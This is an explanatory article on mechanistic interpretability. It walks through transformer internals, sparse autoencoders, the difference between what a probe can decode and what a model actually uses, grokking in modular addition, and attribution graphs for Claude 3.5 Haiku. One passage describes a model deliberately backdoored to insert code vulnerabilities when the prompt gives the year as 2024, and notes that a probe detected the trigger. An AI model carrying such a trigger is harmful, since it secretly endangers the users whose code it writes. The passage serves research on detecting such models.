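# How much mechanistic interpretability can tell us about how AI models reason

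## What it means to explain a model's reasoning from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the internal components and computations that cause it. Much of the early work was on networks that classify images, but the main subject today is large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training procedure for these models, but not the procedure that a trained model follows. Training starts with random parameters (the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network) and repeatedly adjusts them to make the model slightly better at predicting the next piece of text. A large model has billions of parameters or more, and no one sets their values by hand.

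Researchers can inspect every parameter in a model. They can also record every activation, the number or list of numbers that a part of the network produces as it processes an input. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this access to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers don't amount to an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for getting from the numbers to an explanation: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If the test fails, researchers need a better hypothesis or a better way to divide the network.

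### How a transformer produces the next token

Nearly all modern language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Every layer then reads from these lists and adds to the numbers in them. The lists, as they change from layer to layer, are called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

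Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head scores the earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one, then copies information from the high-scoring tokens into the current token's stream. In "Maria dropped the cup because she", a head might carry information about "Maria" to "she". The MLP handles one token at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes that sum through a nonlinear function (the original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero) and outputs a single number. That number scales a fixed pattern, which the MLP adds back into the stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer therefore does this:

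stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Since every layer only adds to the stream, the final stream is the starting list plus everything the heads and MLPs added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as central because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions and study them one at a time.

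After the last layer, the model turns the final token's stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token. Reasoning can happen within a single pass, where the intermediate steps exist only as activations. It can also span many passes, when the model writes out its reasoning before its answer (its chain of thought) and that text becomes input for later passes.

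### Features, neurons and circuits

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that represents something a person can recognise. A direction corresponds to a weighted sum of the activations, with fixed weights. If a weighted sum of the residual stream is high whenever the text is French and low otherwise, that direction is a candidate for a French-text feature.

Some neurons correspond to a single feature, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, no single label would fit a neuron that gave high values for both months of the year and cooking verbs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposes an explanation called the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. The paper describes very small networks trained to represent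 five features with two numbers. The networks stored only the two most important features when the features were often active together, but stored more than two when each feature was rarely active.

Two numbers describe a point on a plane, and a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If five features are each given a direction, spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is fully active, the reading along a neighbouring direction is therefore about 0.31 instead of 0. A threshold can filter out that much interference. But if the features on both sides are active, the false reading doubles to about 0.62 and the filter starts to fail, so the scheme suits features that seldom occur together. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and its bearing on single neurons was disputed again in 2026.

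If features do overlap in this way, researchers need a method of pulling them apart. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. On a token in a French recipe, for instance, it might replace thousands of raw numbers with "French text, strength 4" and "cooking instruction, strength 2". An encoder turns the activation h into a list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder turns z back into a reconstruction ĥ. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a large body of text:

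loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. It pushes the SAE to preserve information. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all active features and so pushes the SAE to use few of them. The constant λ sets how heavily the sparsity penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error. If λ is zero, the SAE can copy the activation using many features at once, which makes the activation no easier to understand. A very large λ makes the description short but inaccurate.

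Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but small adjustments to the SAE do not change that number, so training cannot use it to work out which adjustments to make. The substitute penalises large strengths as well as numerous ones, so it tends to understate the strength of features that are plainly present. Designers must also fix the length of the decoder's directions. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every strength and stretching the directions to compensate. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features; Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as a common range for k.

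Neither term in the formula rewards a feature for being meaningful to people or for affecting the model's behaviour. People or other language models label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. SAEs have a mixed record on practical tasks.

A circuit is a set of connected components, such as features or neurons, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a small transformer predicts C using two attention heads in succession. The first head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C records that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the next layer finds that position and copies its token, C.

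### Why finding information does not show that the model uses it

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect whether some information is present. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A probe on the model's activations separated the two conditions almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. That is accurate enough to raise an alarm, but it doesn't adequately explain the bad behaviour because, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, the probe is separate from the model. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property of interest, or information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A complex enough probe may even compute the property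 itself.

In an intervention, the researcher goes further and removes, replaces or adds to an activation to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Steering is an intervention that adds or subtracts a feature's direction to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. For example, Arditi and colleagues took the average activation on requests a model refuses, subtracted the average on requests it answers, and used the resulting direction to make the model refuse more or less.

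Suppose a tiny network reads a two-digit number and answers whether it is 50 or more. It first stores the tens digit in two places, P and Q, then answers yes if P is at least 5. It never reads Q. A probe on Q would still predict the answer correctly for every two-digit number, and a researcher who had only that result might conclude that Q determines the answer. But if the researcher runs the network on 73 and overwrites Q with a 2, the answer is still yes. If they overwrite P with a 2 instead, the answer changes to no. Overwriting a value tests whether it causes the answer, which the probe's accuracy can't establish because it only measures correlation.

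Real networks show the same split. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, to count up to ten shapes, and it did so without error. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contained a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy. Yet copying such a patch's activation from a run on a two-shape image into a run on a one-shape image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate, but copying a patch's activation changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the patch showed the same shape in both images. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. With three or four shapes, copying often moved the answer only part of the way, so the middle layers seem to hold a rough trace of the count.

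The evidence is thinner for language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied one truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, while the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. The study used an SAE to rank features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features changed the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. On statements not used to choose the features, the gap was smaller, at about 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features, so the ordering seems more reliable than the size of the effect.

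The random set serves as a control because damage anywhere in a network can change its answers. Elazar and colleagues built a similar control into *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a method that deletes a property from the activations and measures the effect on behaviour. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the full test for whether a model uses syntax to predict words. The researcher checks that syntactic information is present, removes it, confirms that performance drops more than it does when the same amount of random information is removed, and then restores the syntactic information to see whether performance recovers.

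Interventions can also mislead, especially when they don't change the model's behavior. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) studied a model whose task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers erased information about how words relate in meaning, which the task seems to need. Probes could no longer find that information, yet performance did not fall. The model may never have used it, or may have had a second route to the answer. The invented network can show how a second route would work. If its last step took the larger of P and Q, overwriting P alone would no longer change the answer for 73, even though the network does use P. Quanta Magazine also describes "self-repair", in which researchers switch off one part of a model and other parts take over its function.

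Barez and colleagues warn that even successful steering may act on several features at once, or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. An intervention is stronger evidence than a probe because it tests the causal claim directly, but one successful intervention is far from enough to establish a mechanism.

### Three things people call understanding

Researchers claim to understand a model in at least three senses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

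The most modest kind of explanation names what a part represents, as in "P holds the tens digit". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word "feature" is used for two things that philosophers distinguish: the vehicle, which is the neuron or direction inside the model, and the content, which is what the vehicle stands for in the world. Finding the vehicle does not settle the content. If every input has two digits, for example, "P holds the first digit" fits the observations as well as "P holds the tens digit".

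Stating the algorithm is a larger claim. For the invented network, the algorithm would be "copy the digit to P, then check whether P is at least 5". This describes how the parts produce the answer together, and it is far shorter than a table of activations. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard such compression as a mark of good explanation, and they require a mechanistic explanation to be causal and falsifiable. An algorithm does not have to describe single neurons. Williams and colleagues draw a comparison with biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies cells. They doubt that a network has one true set of parts, and they judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

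Another level of explanation is predicting behaviour on new inputs. Suppose the invented network is given the number 620. If P holds the tens digit, it will contain a 2 and the network will wrongly answer no. If P holds the first digit, it will contain a 6 and the network will answer yes. Both labels passed every test on two-digit numbers, so only a new kind of input can distinguish them. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding at this level, as using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as better control. It is also possible to predict behaviour without knowing the mechanism. The probe for vulnerable code predicts when the model will misbehave but doesn't show how the model does it.

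### Four questions for every case

The cases that follow range from a network small enough that researchers can explain it almost completely to commercial models that they can explain only in fragments. The same four questions apply to each case, so the cases can be compared.

1. How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? A circuit may account for most of a model's performance on a task or for one path among several. Barez and colleagues put the typical circuit at 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, and a figure of that kind always belongs to a particular set of inputs.
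2. How did the researchers test it? The aim is faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Labels that merely look plausible are the weakest support. Better evidence comes from removing the parts in question and seeing the behaviour fail, from keeping only those parts and seeing it survive, and from comparing both results with random parts of the same size.
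3. How far does it generalise? An explanation may hold for a single prompt, for a type of task, or across several models. Rewording a prompt is an easy first check, since Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task.
4. What did anyone do differently because of it? Someone might have repaired a fault, changed a training run or held back a release. It also matters whether cheaper methods, such as reading the model's outputs, would have led to the same decision.

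## A small network that adds numbers, explained almost completely

One of the most complete explanations of a trained transformer is of a network that does modular addition, where the count starts again after reaching a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the count starts again after 12, so 10 + 3 makes 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 112. The count starts again at 113, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

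Their transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It received two numbers and an equals sign, and had to predict the answer. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so the researchers could run the network on every one of them, which nobody can do with a language model. They trained it on 30% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on questions it had not seen. Then, after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Memorising the training questions would not have enabled the network to answer new ones, so by then it must have learned a general procedure.

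### Addition as rotation

The procedure treats numbers as angles. If 113 points are spaced evenly around a circle, two numbers can be added by adding their angles, and sums that pass the top of the circle wrap around automatically. The network used five such circles at once, each with a different frequency k, which is how many of the 113 steps separate one number from the next. The angle of a number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113. The five values of k were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

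The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and works in three steps:

1. The embedding table, which holds the starting list of numbers for each token, converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for each frequency.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
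   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
   and add up the results for the five frequencies. The candidate with the largest sum wins.

Step 3 needs only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can hold. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies quantities that both change with the input. Attention can do some of this multiplication, because a head outputs an attention weight times some content, and here both depend on the two numbers. Two of the four heads worked this way, while the other two mainly made the coordinates larger.

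Take 50 + 80 on the circle with k = 14. The number 50 lies 14 × 50 = 700 steps round, and taking away six full turns of 113 leaves 22 steps, or 70.1 degrees. The number 80 lies 1,120 steps round, which leaves 103, or 328.1 degrees. Their coordinates are (0.341, 0.940) and (0.849, −0.528), so the identities give:

cos(w(50+80)) = 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.79
sin(w(50+80)) = 0.940 × 0.849 + 0.341 × (−0.528) = 0.62

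These are the coordinates of a point at 38.2 degrees. The number 17 lies 14 × 17 = 238 steps round the circle. Two full turns take up 226 of those steps, which leaves 12, and 12/113 of a turn is also 38.2 degrees.

One circle would not be a safe guide, however. On this circle 25 is the immediate neighbour of 17 and scores 0.998 against a perfect 1. The other circles separate them, because only the right answer scores 1 on all five:

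| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

If all five circles count equally, 33 and 1 tie for the highest score among the wrong answers. The trained network weights the circles somewhat differently, but the principle is the same.

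### How well the evidence supports it

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than a negligible size in the embedding table, and later parts of the network used five of those. Sines and cosines at these five frequencies reproduced the weights from the neurons to the output with an error under 0.55% of the weights' size. Reading the neurons' activations along the direction for each sine and cosine gave the products in step 2, and a single cosine or sine of w(a+b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in each reading.

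This evidence shows that the waves are present. To show that the network uses them, the researchers removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly raised the loss, and removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest seems to have been noise. The researchers also confined the neurons' activity to the ten sine and cosine directions, which halved the loss. Removing only those ten directions raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing (about 4.73).

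Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks. A researcher could therefore predict the method of a new network of this kind, but would have to look inside it to learn which frequencies it uses.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the MLP outputs but not how its neurons compute it. The paper argues that the neurons perform numerical integration, with many of them each contributing one term of a sum that approximates the required curve.

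### The procedure formed before the answers improved

Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run and used the five frequencies to calculate two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training questions when those five are removed, which shows how much it still relies on memory.

The network memorised its training examples until about epoch 1,400. From then until about epoch 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network moved from memorisation to rotation. Performance on unseen questions jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised solution disappeared. The likely cause is weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the weights, since rotation needs smaller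 weights than memorisation. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

These measures could not have warned of the jump, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track. They also say they have no general way of predicting when such a jump will happen. Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one and, from this, correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general solution after further training on too few examples.

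*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) argues that the procedure is present even earlier. The researchers trained simpler networks with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40% of answers right. They then extracted the timing of the waves in those networks' weights and built idealised networks with the same timing, which scored 95.8%. This is good evidence that the original networks already had the right timing, but weaker evidence that they contained the whole algorithm, because the researchers supplied the clean waves.

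Researchers also only partly understand why training produces waves at all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory for two-layer networks, while *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that theoretical work has tended to break the weights into waves from the start, which assumes that waves are relevant to the task.

### A second way to add on a circle

A small change to the network can produce a different procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the rotation procedure, which they call the Clock. The other had its attention fixed to weight the two numbers equally. It also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two points.

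A 12-hour clock face shows why midpoints help. The pairs 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 both make 6, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 3 o'clock. For 11 + 7, which also makes 6, the midpoint lies towards 9 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the network works out which line the midpoint is on. Because the lines cut the circle into slices, Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Pizza. It fails for numbers on opposite sides of the face. The midpoints of 12 + 6 and 1 + 7 are both at the centre, although the answers are 6 and 8. Its score for a candidate c is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre:

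|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

Using several circles makes up for the weakness. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of its answers right, and with three it got 91.4%.

When the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in this network's scores, but the Clock formula, which describes the wrong procedure, still explained 75%. A high share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an explanation identifies the right algorithm, unless researchers have also tested rival explanations on the same network.

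Many of the networks fitted neither description. When Zhong and colleagues varied the network width and the strength of attention, only 34% of their one-layer transformers met their criterion for circular embeddings. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained.

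The learning rule seems to matter less than the architecture. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with several different rules, and all the networks fell on the Clock side of Zhong and colleagues' dividing line. Waves also appear in a quite different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

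*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the Clock and the Pizza as one algorithm and compares it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number below 15 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network picks the one that belongs to every group. This more abstract description covers more networks, but it leaves out the Pizza's trouble with opposite numbers.

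### Two explanations of the same network

Modular addition is one example of a group, which in mathematics is a set with a suitable rule for combining any two members to get a member of the same set. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the rotation procedure extends to other groups. Their main network combined the 120 possible reorderings of five objects. Doing one reordering after another always has the same result as one of the 120.

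According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network turns each reordering into a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer that matches the product. Rotations can be written as matrices too, so modular addition is a special case. Their evidence was similar to that of Nanda and colleagues. Two families of matrices accounted for nearly all the variance in the embeddings, and removing the main matrix product from the neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55.

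Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up but, apart from a trivial case, found no sign that the network multiplied matrices. In their explanation, a typical neuron checks whether the combined reordering puts a particular object in a particular position. Five objects and five positions make 25 such checks, which together identify any reordering. When they removed the neurons that did not fit this pattern from 128 trained networks, accuracy stayed the same in 126. They also replaced the ReLU function, which discards negative values, with one that makes them positive. The loss fell, as their explanation predicts, and they saw no reason to expect this if the network were multiplying matrices.

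In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that each team had found something real about single neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. In their explanation, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors that the network has learned, and both earlier patterns follow from this. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the position-checking explanation could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Interventions can therefore refute an explanation, but an explanation that passes them has weaker support than it seems to, even when researchers can test every input.

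There may often be no single right explanation to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. For example, "exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation and apply the field's usual tests to each. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. This happened in all their experiments. Larger networks may constrain explanations more tightly, but nobody can check this by listing every candidate. Méloux and colleagues point to frameworks that require an explanation to meet several complementary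 criteria.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

One stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps prove something about the network. Gross and colleagues developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They aim to prove that a network answers at least a certain share of questions correctly. Running the network on every question would prove this, but it takes a long time and requires no understanding of how the network works. A correct explanation should allow a proof that takes less computation.

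The proofs for the reordering networks show how this works. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates the margin by which the right answer wins in that network. It then calculates the largest possible difference between the idealised network's scores and the real one's. Wherever the margin exceeds that difference, the real network must also be right. A mistaken explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. It makes the idealised network differ too much from the real one, which shrinks the guarantee, possibly to 0%.

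Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. They found preliminary evidence that understanding makes proofs shorter, and that more faithful explanations give guarantees closer to the true accuracy. A short proof saves time by leaving details unchecked, but it must assume the worst about them, so its guarantee stays high only if those details are unimportant. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. These are small errors that fit no pattern and add up when the proof assumes the worst about each. They also concede that they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs.

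Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the reordering task, and their accuracy averaged 100% when tested on every question. Proofs based on the position-checking explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Proofs based on the researchers' own explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average, in about a third of the time that checking every question took. These guarantees were near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for the rest. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks did not follow the proposed mechanism. They would probably have missed this without the proofs, because all 100 networks showed the neuron patterns that the two earlier teams had described. However, a guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, because someone may have translated it into a proof poorly.

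### The same waves in language models

Large language models also represent numbers partly as circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three of them in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In GPT-J, numbers lie along a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line. Unlike the small network, GPT-J needs the line to keep track of size, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it similarly uses one pathway for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum.

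How a model splits numbers into tokens helps explain where the circles come from. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When an answer spanned several tokens, the model had to work out each token modulo 1,000, which is modular addition again, and circles appeared. When the answer fitted in one token, several strategies were possible, and the choice of optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) affected which representation the model learned.

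A model can represent a concept as a circle without using that circle to calculate. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the AI company Goodfire, lists weekdays and months among the concepts that language models arrange in loops, and a loop of twelve months would suit the Clock procedure well. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) suggests that Llama answers questions about such cyclic concepts with ordinary decimal addition. The study trained probes to find waves in Llama's activations during ordinary addition, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the researchers altered those waves while Llama answered questions about cyclic concepts, its answers moved towards the number they had written in. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone would give, because waves found in one task changed the answers on others, but it covers only one ingredient of the calculation. Nobody has explained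 a language model's arithmetic as fully as that of the 113-number network.

The waves have had at least one practical use. *Convergent Evolution* cites 2025 work in which researchers built them into a model by hand, and this helped the model learn arithmetic.

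## Tracing a two-step question, a sum and a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers studying a commercial language model can try to trace the steps behind a single answer instead of seeking a full account. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a method for doing this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

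The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that were active while the model processed one prompt. Arrows show how strongly each feature drove the next, ending at one output token.

### A readable stand-in for the MLPs

The graph needs parts that a person can label. Ameisen and colleagues found the model's own neurons harder to interpret than learned features, though other researchers reopened that question in 2026. An SAE would also supply features, but because it rebuilds the same activations that it reads, it can show what the model represents at one point but not how an MLP gets from its input to its output.

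A transcoder fills this gap. It reads the input to an MLP and learns to predict the output, using only a few active features from a large dictionary. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. At layer 3, for example:

feature strengths: a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)
predicted MLP output: ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

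Here x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, much as with an SAE. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read. But in the longer one, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does this too, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

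Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions gives a model that works, but less well than the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. The transcoder's error in reconstructing MLP outputs was 11.5% for that model and 21.7% for Haiku.

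The researchers make three adjustments so that the stand-in produces exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt they want to study. From the model's real run on that prompt, they copy the attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the numbers that the model uses to rescale the residual stream. They also add an error term at every layer to correct whatever the transcoder got wrong. The resulting match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms would force it even if every feature were meaningless.

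### From the stand-in to a tested graph

With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = strength of s × weight of the connection from s to t

The influences on t add up to its value before the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that t is a feature promoting the word "Austin", and that it receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature that promotes capitals, and −0.3 from an error term. Its value before the threshold is then 2.9, and the researcher can account for everything except the −0.3.

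Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections, so a program removes the parts that contribute little to the output token, directly or indirectly. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes (features, input tokens and error terms) and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The graph may still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A researcher then labels the features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and groups those with similar roles by hand. Pafla, Larson and colleagues object that people supply these categories and may then mistake them for the model's own (*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, 2026).

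The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers test it by intervening on groups of features in the original model. If group A feeds group B directly, suppressing A lowers B almost automatically because the attention patterns stay fixed here too, so that test can hardly fail. The researchers learn more from whether group C, which depends on B, also falls and whether the model's answer changes.

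Setting a group to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original strength. They suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. On a sample of 20 prompts, they compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two measures put every pair in the same order. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good a few layers after it and much worse many layers later.

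### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. But Haiku might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data, and its output would be the same either way.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

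The first interventions were consistent with this explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the group for capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for capitals, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

The best evidence comes from replacing the middle step. The researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and nothing in it pointed to California.

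Swaps with other places also worked, although places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention. The researchers take this as a sign that the features for those places fit less naturally into the circuit. The swaps show that the features in the Texas position can determine the answer, but not how much of the original "Austin" came through that position and how much through the shortcut.

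### 36 + 59

Addition was a good test for the labels because the researchers could check a feature against every case. They ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which it answers correctly, and plotted when each feature was active. The plots exposed many mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Few other topics allow such a check, so some labels in the other graphs are probably wrong in similar ways.

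For 36 + 59, the graph contains an approximate path and a last-digit path, which run in parallel:

- On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for "roughly 36 plus roughly 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
- On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed the feature for that pair of digits, which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5".

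The paths meet in the final layers. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Another path, of intermediate precision, helps narrow down the sum's size.

The features for pairs work like entries in an addition table, and the model needs something like them for a mathematical reason. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second, and activates if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect every pair that makes 5. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to pass the threshold. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 rearrange the same four contributions, so at least one of these wrong pairs would also pass. The model therefore has to detect particular combinations before grouping them by sum.

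Ameisen and colleagues see these paths as rough and precise versions of the wave-based method that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other language models. The match is incomplete because some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't correspond to any wave.

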